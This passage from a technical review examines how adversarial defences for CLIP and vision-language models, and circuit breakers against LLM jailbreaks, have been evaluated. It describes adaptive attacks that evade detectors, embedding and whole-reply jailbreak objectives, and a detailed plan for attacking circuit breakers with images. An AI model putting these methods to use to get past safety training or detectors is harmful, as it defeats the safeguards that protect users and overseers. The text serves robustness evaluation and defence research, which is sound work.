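Sheng and colleagues report that R-TPT raised average accuracy on eight image sets from 3.0% to 41.2% under attack at 4/255. On one of these sets, made up of aircraft photographs, every method scored exactly the same with and without the attack, including undefended CLIP, which scored 23.9%. In Xing and colleagues' tests, a weaker attack, at 1/255, reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy on the same set to zero, so Sheng and colleagues' attack probably never ran on those photographs. Excluding them raises R-TPT's average to 43.7%, so the apparent error didn't inflate the defence's result, but it shows why an evaluator should check every attack on the undefended model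 first.

Prompt tuning contributes little to R-TPT's robustness. On a smaller version of CLIP attacked at 1/255, tuning with the older TPT loss raised accuracy from 2.4% to 3.6%, whereas averaging the views alone raised it to 41.3%. The complete method reached 45.8%. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports a similar result on a larger CLIP, where weighted averaging scored 61.6% under attack and R-TPT scored 61.9%.

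A more recent defence does its heavy computation only on suspicious pictures. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edit one layer of CLIP's encoder so that it responds strongly to the shift in activations that attacks usually cause, and hardly at all to ordinary pictures. The edit works like a backdoor, which an attacker would normally plant. If the response exceeds a threshold, the defence (BaP) takes two gradient steps away from the picture's current features and one towards the region that ordinary pictures occupy.

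Wang and colleagues compared BaP with other defences on the 16 image sets that Xing and colleagues used, with attacks at 1/255:

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | Under attack | Average time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 3 ms |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 34 ms |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 176 ms |
| BaP | 61.1% | 52.3% | 31 ms |

BaP takes about 4 milliseconds on an ordinary picture and 57 on an adversarial one. Its average time is based on the assumption that half the pictures are adversarial.

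TTC's 24.5% is well below the 39.2% its designers measured at the same budget. The two teams may have used different versions of CLIP, and small differences in the attack can also affect the result, so a score for one of these defences means little without the details of the test.

### Attackers who do not know about the defence

The TTC and R-TPT papers test their defences in the same way. Both compute adversarial images against undefended CLIP, with full access to its weights, and then give those images to the defended version. Sheng and colleagues write that "the adversarial examples are calculated on CLIP before adaptation". This is a transfer attack on the defended system, although papers sometimes call it a white-box attack.

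The argument for the procedure is that real attackers may know no more than the attacker it simulates. Sheng and colleagues point out that attackers can download an open model but don't know what algorithm the victim runs on top of it. Malik, Naseer and Khan also call the assumption realistic. It fits some third parties, such as somebody who posts a doctored picture online and can't know which products will process it or what each will do to it first. A company may reasonably want a defence that stops such images, especially one that adds only a few milliseconds to each ordinary request.

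The argument against relying on a secret algorithm is that a company can't replace its defence every time somebody works out what it is. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide allows only secrets that are easy to replace. The code for TTC and R-TPT is also public, so an attacker can download the defence along with the model. Even without the code, a malicious user can send many pictures to a product and learn from the answers.

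Both arguments can be right because they concern different claims. The usual test measures how well a defence stops images made to attack another system. Robust accuracy is accuracy on the worst images an attacker could make within the budget when attacking the model and defence together. Results from the usual test alone can support a claim of protection against attackers who do not know about the defence, but they are little evidence of robustness.

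Adversarial images computed against plain CLIP are also unusually easy to disrupt. Malik, Naseer and Khan only added random noise of up to 48/255 to every picture. Accuracy under attack at 4/255 rose from 0.01% to 60.5%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by roughly ten points. TTC scored 69.7% in the same tests, so noise alone accounts for most of its apparent robustness. An attacker who knew about the noise could counter it by using EOT.

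The same study found that weak noise moves an adversarial image's features slightly less than an ordinary image's (TTC's "false stability"), but strong noise moves them much more. Malik, Naseer and Khan therefore replaced TTC's detector with one that adds noise of up to 24/255 and triggers the counterattack when the features move far. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy under attack barely changed.

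They argue that assuming an unaware attacker is appropriate here, because the detector uses noise only to decide whether to act and leaves the original picture unchanged. But when the detector misses an attack, the picture goes to plain CLIP, which gets almost every attacked picture wrong. An informed attacker would look for an image that CLIP misclassifies and whose features move no more under noise than an ordinary picture's. The published scores don't measure how hard such an image is to find.

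### Accuracy that rises with the budget

ReACT-CLIP, a defence from 2026, shows how misleading the usual test can be. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, start from the observation that a strong attack needs a stronger correction than a weak one. The defence estimates the strength from the picture itself, by adding weak noise to one copy and stronger noise to another. If the features move by $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$, it computes

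$$r = \frac{d_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}}, \qquad \sigma = 0.03 + 0.042\,r$$

where σ is the strength of the noise to use for the correction. If the features move by 0.2 under weak noise and 0.5 under stronger noise, $r$ is 1.5 and σ is 0.093. The defence then makes ten copies of the picture with noise of that strength and averages their features. It moves the picture's features to this average and the same distance again beyond it, in the hope of undoing the attack.

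The defence uses a separate check to determine whether to apply the correction. It compares CLIP's class probabilities for the picture with those for a slightly altered copy, and adds a measure of the difference to $r$. If the sum is below 0.7, the defence leaves the picture's features unchanged.

Averaged over 12 image sets, ReACT-CLIP kept about 60% accuracy at every budget from 1/255 to 32/255, while plain CLIP fell to nearly zero. At 32/255 an attacker may change each pixel value by an eighth of its full range, so this would be a remarkable result if the attack came close to the worst case. The results on Caltech101, a set of photographs of objects, show that it didn't:

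| Budget | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.42% | 85.42% |
| 1/255 | 81.33% | 81.81% |
| 4/255 | 82.14% | 84.83% |
| 8/255 | 80.07% | 84.36% |
| 16/255 | 80.35% | 85.49% |

With 100 attack steps, accuracy rises from 81.81% at a budget of 1/255 to 85.49% at 16/255. As explained earlier, true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. The difference is about 320 of the 8,677 test pictures, too many for the defence's random noise to explain. Accuracy at 16/255 is even slightly higher than with no attack.

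This happens because the researchers computed the attacked images against plain CLIP before applying the defence, so in their words the attack "does not observe the defensive intervention". A bigger budget lets the search push the features further from their original position, which increases plain CLIP's error but also makes the attack easier to detect. With ten-step attacks on Caltech101, ReACT-CLIP's check flagged 89% of the attacked images at 1/255 and all of them at 16/255. Malik, Aremu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy at 1/255 to the difficulty of telling weak attacks from ordinary pictures. An attacker who knew about the defence and had a budget of 16/255 could make smaller changes that are harder to detect.

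Running the attack for longer also raises accuracy. On Caltech101 at 4/255, going from 10 steps to 100 raised accuracy from 82.1% to 84.8% with ReACT-CLIP, from 37.7% to 45.7% with TTC, and from 74.6% to 84.1% with AOM, an older defence that corrects every picture with noise of a fixed strength. Ten times as many steps should make an attack on the defended system stronger, or at least no weaker. Here the extra steps only fit the images more closely to plain CLIP, which isn't the model being tested. The researchers also used AutoAttack, but that doesn't solve the problem if it too runs against plain CLIP.

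AOM also did better under attack than without it, averaging 55.9% accuracy over the 12 image sets on pictures attacked at 1/255 and 50.6% on ordinary pictures. One plausible reason is that the attack uses the correct answer to decide which way to push the features. A defence that pushes them back past their starting point may then move them closer to the correct class than they were originally. Malik, Aremu and colleagues describe a related problem they call label leakage, in which a defence gets credit for correcting pictures that CLIP had misclassified before any attack. They avoid it by attacking only pictures that plain CLIP gets right. That makes the comparison fairer, but the attack still takes no account of the defence.

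This evidence shows that ReACT-CLIP's 85.49% isn't a measurement of robustness at 16/255, where the true figure is at most about 80% according to the table. It doesn't prove that ReACT-CLIP would fail completely against an informed attacker.

### Attacks aimed at the defence

Defences have performed much worse when researchers included them in the attack. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, re-evaluated six recent test-time defences for CLIP. All six failed under basic adaptive attacks, and their robustness had been substantially overstated.

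The paper traces the failures to an assumption the six defences share. Each defence measures some property of the image, assumes that its value differs between adversarial and ordinary images, and uses it to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's answer. TTC's τ and ReACT-CLIP's noise score are two such measurements. The assumption may hold for adversarial images computed against undefended CLIP, but an attacker need not use such images. The paper's attack, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), is designed to change the measurement. It avoids computing full gradients through the defence, and an attacker can add it to existing attacks to make them stronger. In experiments on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of a range of test-time defences.

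The more important finding is that basic attacks were enough to break the defences. Their designers appear to have missed failures that ordinary adaptive methods would have found. If only an elaborate new method had worked, one could argue that the designers had tested the defences as well as anyone could at the time.

Some designers have considered adaptive attacks themselves. In an appendix, Xing and colleagues write down an attack on TTC. They approximate the whole counterattack by a single step from a random starting point $\delta_0$, with step size η:

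$$\varphi(x) \approx x + \delta_0 + \eta\, \nabla_{\delta} \lVert f(x + \delta_0) - f(x) \rVert$$

The attacker then uses PGD to maximise the classification loss on $\varphi(x)$, the picture after the defence has changed it. This requires the gradient of an expression that already contains a gradient, which takes more computation but is routine in modern software. Because $\delta_0$ is random, the attacker would probably also average over several draws. Xing and colleagues say that this attack may break their defence, but they report no results for it.

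There may be an easier way past TTC. If the attacker can raise τ above 0.2, the defence stops after adding random noise. In Xing and colleagues' own tests, random noise of that strength left CLIP with only 3.9% accuracy under attack at 1/255 and 0.1% at 4/255. (An image whose features move that much under noise might also be less reliable as an attack, so somebody would have to test this.)

Wang and colleagues did run an adaptive attack on BaP. If $p(x)$ is the response of the edited layer and 1.93 is the detection threshold, the attacker maximises

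$$L_{\text{adapt}}(x) = L(f(x), y) - \beta \max(p(x) - 1.93,\; 0)$$

The first term rewards a wrong answer. The second penalises any response above the threshold, and the weight β sets how much that matters. On ImageNet at 1/255, with ten steps, the remaining accuracy was:

| Weight β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without BaP | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| With BaP | 39.6% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.7% |

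Taking the detector into account lowered BaP's accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%, a drop of nearly a third. Raising β further weakened the attack, because causing a wrong answer and evading the detector compete for the same small pixel changes. At β = 1, the search sacrifices too much of the first to achieve the second. Accuracy on the undefended model also rises, from 0.3% to 2.6%, so the weaker attack isn't a sign that the defence gets stronger when an attacker tries harder to evade it.

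For example, suppose that raising one pixel value by one unit would increase the classification loss by 0.2 and the detector's response by 1.0. At β = 0.1, the net gain is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so a signed step raises the value, which helps to fool the classifier. At β = 1, the net gain is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so the step lowers the value, which reduces the detector's response but makes the correct answer more likely. PGD uses only the sign of the net gain, so the larger term determines the direction of the step.

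The 27.2% is an upper bound, and probably a loose one. Wang and colleagues tried only three weights above zero, and the most effective one may lie between them. Different pictures may also need different weights. An evaluator could count a picture as correct only if the model withstands the attack at every weight, which would lower the score or leave it unchanged. The attack could also work without a fixed weight, for example by pushing towards a wrong answer while the response is below the threshold and towards a lower response whenever it is above.

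A more serious limitation is that the attack's loss leaves out the correction that BaP applies to suspicious images. The attacker therefore optimises images to avoid detection, but not to keep fooling the model after the three gradient steps that follow detection. Some images might be poor at both and still fool the complete system, while others might be easy to detect but hard to correct. An attack on the whole defence would compute the loss on the corrected image, as Xing and colleagues propose for TTC.

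### Models that write text

Results on CLIP don't carry over automatically to VLMs that write text. Wang and colleagues used BaP, TTC and a third defence, ET3, to protect LLaVA's captions for 100 photographs. The attacks were M-Attack, which pulls a picture's features towards another picture, and FOA-Attack, a related method that Jia and colleagues published in 2025. Both could change pixel values by up to 16/255. A GPT model judged the captions, on a scale where undefended LLaVA scores 100 on the original pictures:

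| Defence | Original pictures | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 21.1 | 19.1 |
| TTC | 84.4 | 23.8 | 20.0 |
| ET3 | 87.2 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| BaP | 99.9 | 24.6 | 23.6 |

BaP, the best of the three, recovered only three to five points, and ET3 made the captions worse. With 100 photographs, some of these differences could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues present the result as evidence that BaP generalises to VLMs, but a defence that leaves the caption score at 24.6 out of 100 is too weak for practical use.

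BaP had worked much better on CLIP, where it raised ImageNet accuracy from zero to between 35% and 42% under most of the attacks tried at 4/255. Part of the difference must come from the larger pixel budget. The type of attack may matter too, because the traces of the target picture that M-Attack leaves in its images are probably harder to remove than the fragile patterns that fool plain CLIP. The attacks also used their original settings and were not adapted to evade the defences, so an attacker who knew about them might do better still.

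The evidence for PDA is better in one respect, because Xu and colleagues tested it with EOT. But that attack was barely stronger than plain PGD and was run against a closed model that blocks gradients. An encoder-only attack would avoid both the random wording and the closed model, because it uses neither the question nor the vote.

DiffCAP also tests its defence against EOT and BPDA combined, as well as against transferred images. PixelDefend's collapse under BPDA showed that purification needs this kind of test. DiffCAP adds a stopping rule that depends on the image, so an attack with a fixed amount of noise might not match the defence in use. An evaluator would have to run the real stopping rule on the forward pass and try several amounts of noise on the backward pass.

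*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* tested smoothing on a model that writes text. Smoothing stopped transferred adversarial images but not images computed with expectation over transformation (EOT), so testing only with transferred images would have made the defence look effective.

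## Circuit breakers under image attacks and embedding attacks

Circuit breakers change the language model rather than the image, so that the model can no longer complete a harmful reply. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They reasoned that countless inputs can lead to a harmful reply, but the model has to represent the harmful content internally in every case, so a defence aimed at those representations wouldn't need to anticipate the attack.

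### Rerouting harmful representations

Training uses two sets of examples. One contains harmful replies, often without the user's request, because the request might trigger a refusal. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse harmful requests, examples of refusals.

A frozen copy of the original model processes the same text as the model in training. Let $r_0(x)$ be the copy's internal vector at a chosen layer and $r(x)$ the trained model's vector at the same place. On harmful text, the loss is

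$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\; \cos\left(r(x_{\text{harmful}}),\, r_0(x_{\text{harmful}})\right)\right)$$

Suppose the original vector is (3, 4). If the trained model still produces (3, 4), the cosine and the loss are both 1. If it produces (−4, 3), which is at right angles to the original, the loss is 0. If it produces (−3, −4), the exact opposite, the cosine is −1 but the loss is still 0, because the loss is the maximum of the cosine and 0.

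On ordinary text, the loss is the distance from the original vector:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert r(x_{\text{ordinary}}) - r_0(x_{\text{ordinary}}) \rVert_2$$

At step $t$ of $T$, the training minimises

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) L_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\, \frac{t}{2T}\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

where α is a constant. Rerouting has all the weight at the start, and the two losses have equal weight at the end. For two text models, 150 steps took 20 minutes on one GPU, because the training doesn't have to attack every example as adversarial training does.

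Zou and colleagues started a defended Llama-3 model's reply with the beginning of a harmful answer. The model's internal vectors diverged sharply from the original model's from layer 10 onwards, before it had generated any text itself. In use, such a model tends to break off into a refusal or gibberish.

Circuit breakers do not protect against images that cause wrong answers. They work by rerouting harmful representations inside the model, and mistaking a panda for a dog involves no harmful representation. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

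### The two image tests

Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, an adapter-based model. They froze the vision encoder and the connector and rerouted the vectors at layer 16 of the language model. Training alternated between text examples and photographs paired with harmful requests and replies written by an uncensored language model.

For the test they chose 133 harmful behaviours, each with a picture and a prompt. PGD ran for 1,000 steps at ε = 32/255 towards an affirmative opening, and people labelled the replies. The table shows how often each model complied:

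| Model | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77.4% | 91.0% |
| With a prompt asking it to avoid harm | 12.0% | 96.2% |
| With circuit breakers | 2.3% | 14.3% |

The paper reports that circuit breakers reduced compliance under attack by 84% in relative terms, from 91.0% to 14.3%. The undefended model complied with 121 requests, and the model with circuit breakers complied with 19. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability stayed within half a point of the original.

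The undefended model is a poor test of the attack's strength because it complied with 103 requests even without an attack. The model with a safety prompt is a better test, and there PGD raised compliance from 16 requests to 128, so it could easily overcome an instruction to refuse. Circuit breakers withstood the same attack much better, although compliance still rose from 3 requests to 19. The paper does not describe any restarts or repeated sampling of replies.

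Rando and colleagues tested whether circuit breakers trained on text alone would also stop images. They added them to Chameleon-7B and optimised new images and GCG text strings on the defended model:

| Attack | Unsafe, undefended | Unsafe, defended | Refused, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.3% | 81.3% |
| One image per request, 1-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 0.0% | 66.2% |
| One image per request, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 3.8% | 64.6% |
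| Universal image from 10 requests, embedding shortcut | 72.5% | 6.3% | 45.0% |
| Universal image from 20 requests, embedding shortcut | 72.5% | 10.0% | 53.8% |
| One GCG string per request | 63.8% | 10.0% | 37.5% |

The protection carried over from text to images, as Zou and colleagues' reasoning predicts. The refusal rates fit it too. The universal image trained on ten requests cut refusals from 81.3% to 45.0%, but only 6.3% of replies were unsafe. In about half the cases, the image apparently got past the refusal and the model then failed to write anything harmful. (Some of these replies may be ones that the filter for gibberish removed.)

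The universal image trained on 20 requests worked on 8 of the 80 test requests, whereas separate images made with the same shortcut worked on only 3. A perfect search for each request would have done at least as well as the universal image. With numbers this small, chance could explain the gap, but it is more likely that the separate searches missed images that work.

Rando and colleagues also kept the tokenizer shortcut when they scored these attacks. They used the temperature and target text that had worked best on the undefended model, so the 0.0% is the result of an attack tuned to a different model.

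### Embedding attacks on the text models

A language model turns each word of a prompt into a vector before processing it. In an embedding attack, the attacker directly optimises extra vectors, which need not correspond to any word, using the usual target-text loss. An attacker can feed these vectors to a model whose weights are public, but not to a commercial chatbot.

Zou and colleagues included the embedding attack as a worst case for their text models. Circuit breakers reduced its success rate from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama-3.

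Their own results gave reason to doubt the first figure. PAIR, which only rewrites the prompt in ordinary words, succeeded 23.3% of the time on the same Mistral model. An attacker who can supply arbitrary vectors should normally do better than one who can only write text. The comparison isn't exact, because PAIR replaces the whole request while the embedding attack adds vectors to a fixed one.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-ran the embedding attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* with three changes and no tuning:

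1. They replaced ordinary gradient descent, which was very sensitive to the step size, with signed steps.
2. They started from the vectors of an English instruction. The original attack started from a row of the letter "x", and the models would write the target opening and then continue with more x's.
3. They generated a reply after every five steps, 20 in all for each request, and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

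| Attack | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same with 20 replies | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes cost no extra computation. The published robustness had therefore depended heavily on a badly configured attack.

A judge model scored the replies, and Schwinn and Geisler checked some of its verdicts by hand. Of 20 replies judged harmful, one was actually harmless, but the attack did succeed in other replies to the same request. Three of 20 replies judged harmless were actually harmful. The judge's errors are therefore unlikely to explain the 100% success rate.

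The same attack also reached 100% success on three models without circuit breakers, so these results can't show whether the defence helps. The single-reply success rates of 57.2% and 51.7% would be more useful, but Schwinn and Geisler give no matching figures for the undefended versions.

A later experiment suggests that some benefit remains. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) attacked Llama-3 8B with and without their own version of circuit breakers. Under the HarmBench judge, the defence reduced the success rate of embedding attacks from 78.0% to 48.8%. Under a stricter judge, which they told to look for usable instructions, the rate fell from 36.0% to 12.2%. Under a third judge, WildGuard, it barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.6%.

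Schwinn and Geisler recommend embedding attacks as a sanity check, based on the same idea as the unlimited-budget check for image classifiers. They accept that the idea may not carry over fully to jailbreaks. Even so, if an attacker with this much freedom succeeds only 10% of the time, there is good reason to examine the attack before crediting the defence.

### Optimising for the whole reply

The models that wrote the target opening followed by a row of x's satisfied the attack's loss without producing anything harmful. Circuit breakers make this outcome especially likely because they are meant to interrupt a harmful reply even after it has begun. An attack that optimises only the opening gets no signal about the later part of the reply, which the defence disrupts.

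Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, optimise the expected harmfulness of the whole reply instead. At each step the attack collects $K$ replies $y_i$ and a judge model gives each a score $R_i$. The gradient is approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(R_i - \bar{R}_{-i}\right) \nabla_x \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\bar{R}_{-i}$ is the average score of the other replies. If four replies score 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.73, −0.07, −0.33 and −0.33. The attack makes the first reply more likely and the other three less likely. It usually includes one reply chosen in advance, such as the familiar affirmative opening, because a well-defended model may otherwise produce nothing harmful to learn from.

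With this objective, the success rate of GCG against Llama-3 with circuit breakers rose from 2% to as much as 50%. However, *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) reports that the replies often start to stutter later on, which leaves most of them unusable.

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests. The attack uses a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better jailbreak prompts, and the researchers checked by hand that successes didn't come from fooling the judge. Simko and colleagues built a similar attacker and reached only 38.1% by the HarmBench judge, compared with 83.9% on the undefended model. Their lower figure doesn't cast doubt on the 100%, because they used a different attack and a different version of the defence.

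Circuit breakers are also weaker against conversations with several turns, since Zou and colleagues designed them for single requests. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested the defended Llama-3 against Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of automated attempts, though the automated scoring was not always reliable. Across five other multi-turn tests, *D-Judge* (2026) found that circuit breakers lowered average attack success from 45.6% to 17.0%.

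### From free vectors to pixels

An image also reaches the language model as vectors, so it is tempting to conclude that image attacks on circuit breakers would succeed too. The conclusion doesn't follow. Let $H$ be all the sequences of vectors that an attacker could put in place of the visual tokens. Let $V_\infty$ be the sequences that the encoder and connector can produce from some image, and $V_\varepsilon$ those they can produce within a pixel budget. If $S(h)$ is the probability of a harmful reply to the sequence $h$, then

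$$\max_{h \in V_\varepsilon} S(h) \;\le\; \max_{h \in V_\infty} S(h) \;\le\; \max_{h \in H} S(h)$$

Success with free vectors shows that the right-hand side is high but doesn't determine the other two. Only finding that no free vectors could produce a harmful reply would settle the matter, because then no image could either.

It is hard to tell from counts alone how much the encoder restricts the attacker. LLaVA-1.5-7B converts an image's 338,688 pixel values into 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 2.4 million numbers, so images can reach only a small part of the space of possible vectors. But an embedding attack with 20 free vectors, for example, adjusts only 81,920 numbers, fewer than an image attack with no limit on pixel changes.

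Rando and colleagues' results give some direct evidence that the restriction matters. Universal images trained on 20 requests succeeded against circuit breakers 10.0% of the time with the embedding shortcut, which can output any vector, and 1.3% of the time with the more restricted 1-hot shortcut. The gap was proportionally much smaller on the undefended model, where the rates were 72.5% and 51.3%.

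Some of the flaws that Schwinn and Geisler corrected may not have affected the image test. PGD normally takes signed steps already, and a photograph is a more natural starting point than a row of x's. But an image attacker would probably benefit from sampling more replies and from using an objective that covers the whole reply. Zou and colleagues' image attack aimed only at an affirmative opening. With that kind of target, GCG had a 2% success rate on Llama-3, compared with up to 50% with a better target.

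The embedding results therefore make the 14.3% look like an underestimate without showing by how much.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run an adaptive image attack on a VLM with circuit breakers. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a large comparison of image jailbreaks and defences, includes strong white-box attacks such as UMK but does not cover circuit breakers.

The test would be fairly easy to set up, because circuit breakers add no random or non-differentiable step to the model. It could start from Zou and colleagues' 133 behaviours and change the following:

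| Choice | Zou and colleagues' image test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | An affirmative opening | A judge's score for the whole reply, after a first stage with the target-text loss |
| Optimiser | PGD for 1,000 steps | APGD, and PGD with several step sizes, until success stops rising |
| Restarts | None described | Five, from the original picture, random noise and images that worked on the undefended model |
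| Sampling | None described | 20 replies, with success reported for one reply and for any of the 20 |
| Pixel budget | 32/255 | 8/255, 16/255, 32/255 and no limit |

Geisler and colleagues' objective works on images without modification because it needs only the gradient of $\log p(y_i \mid x)$, which PGD already computes for the target text. The evaluator could spread the 20 replies over different stages of the search, as Schwinn and Geisler did. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats how computation is divided between optimising the input and sampling replies as a part of the attack that an evaluator can tune, like the step size.

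The same attack should also be run on the undefended model, with the same number of replies. If it succeeded 100% of the time on both models, the test could not show whether the defense helps. People would have to read the replies, because an automated judge can misclassify stuttering text.

At the earlier estimate of 20 TFLOPs per step, running 1,000 steps on each of the 133 requests would take about seven hours on a GPU that sustains 100 TFLOPs per second. The whole search would take roughly four weeks on one GPU, or a few days on eight, because LLaVA-NeXT can produce about five times as many visual tokens as that estimate assumes, and five restarts at each of four budgets make 20 runs. Generating and judging replies would add to this time.

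An additional run that attacks the visual token embeddings directly, with the encoder removed, would help to explain the result. If freely optimized vectors succeed and images with unlimited perturbations fail, the protection depends partly on what this encoder can produce, and it might disappear in a VLM with a different one. If images with unlimited perturbations succeed but those within 32/255 fail, circuit breakers would stop a third party who has to hide the attack in an ordinary picture, but not a malicious user, who can send any image.
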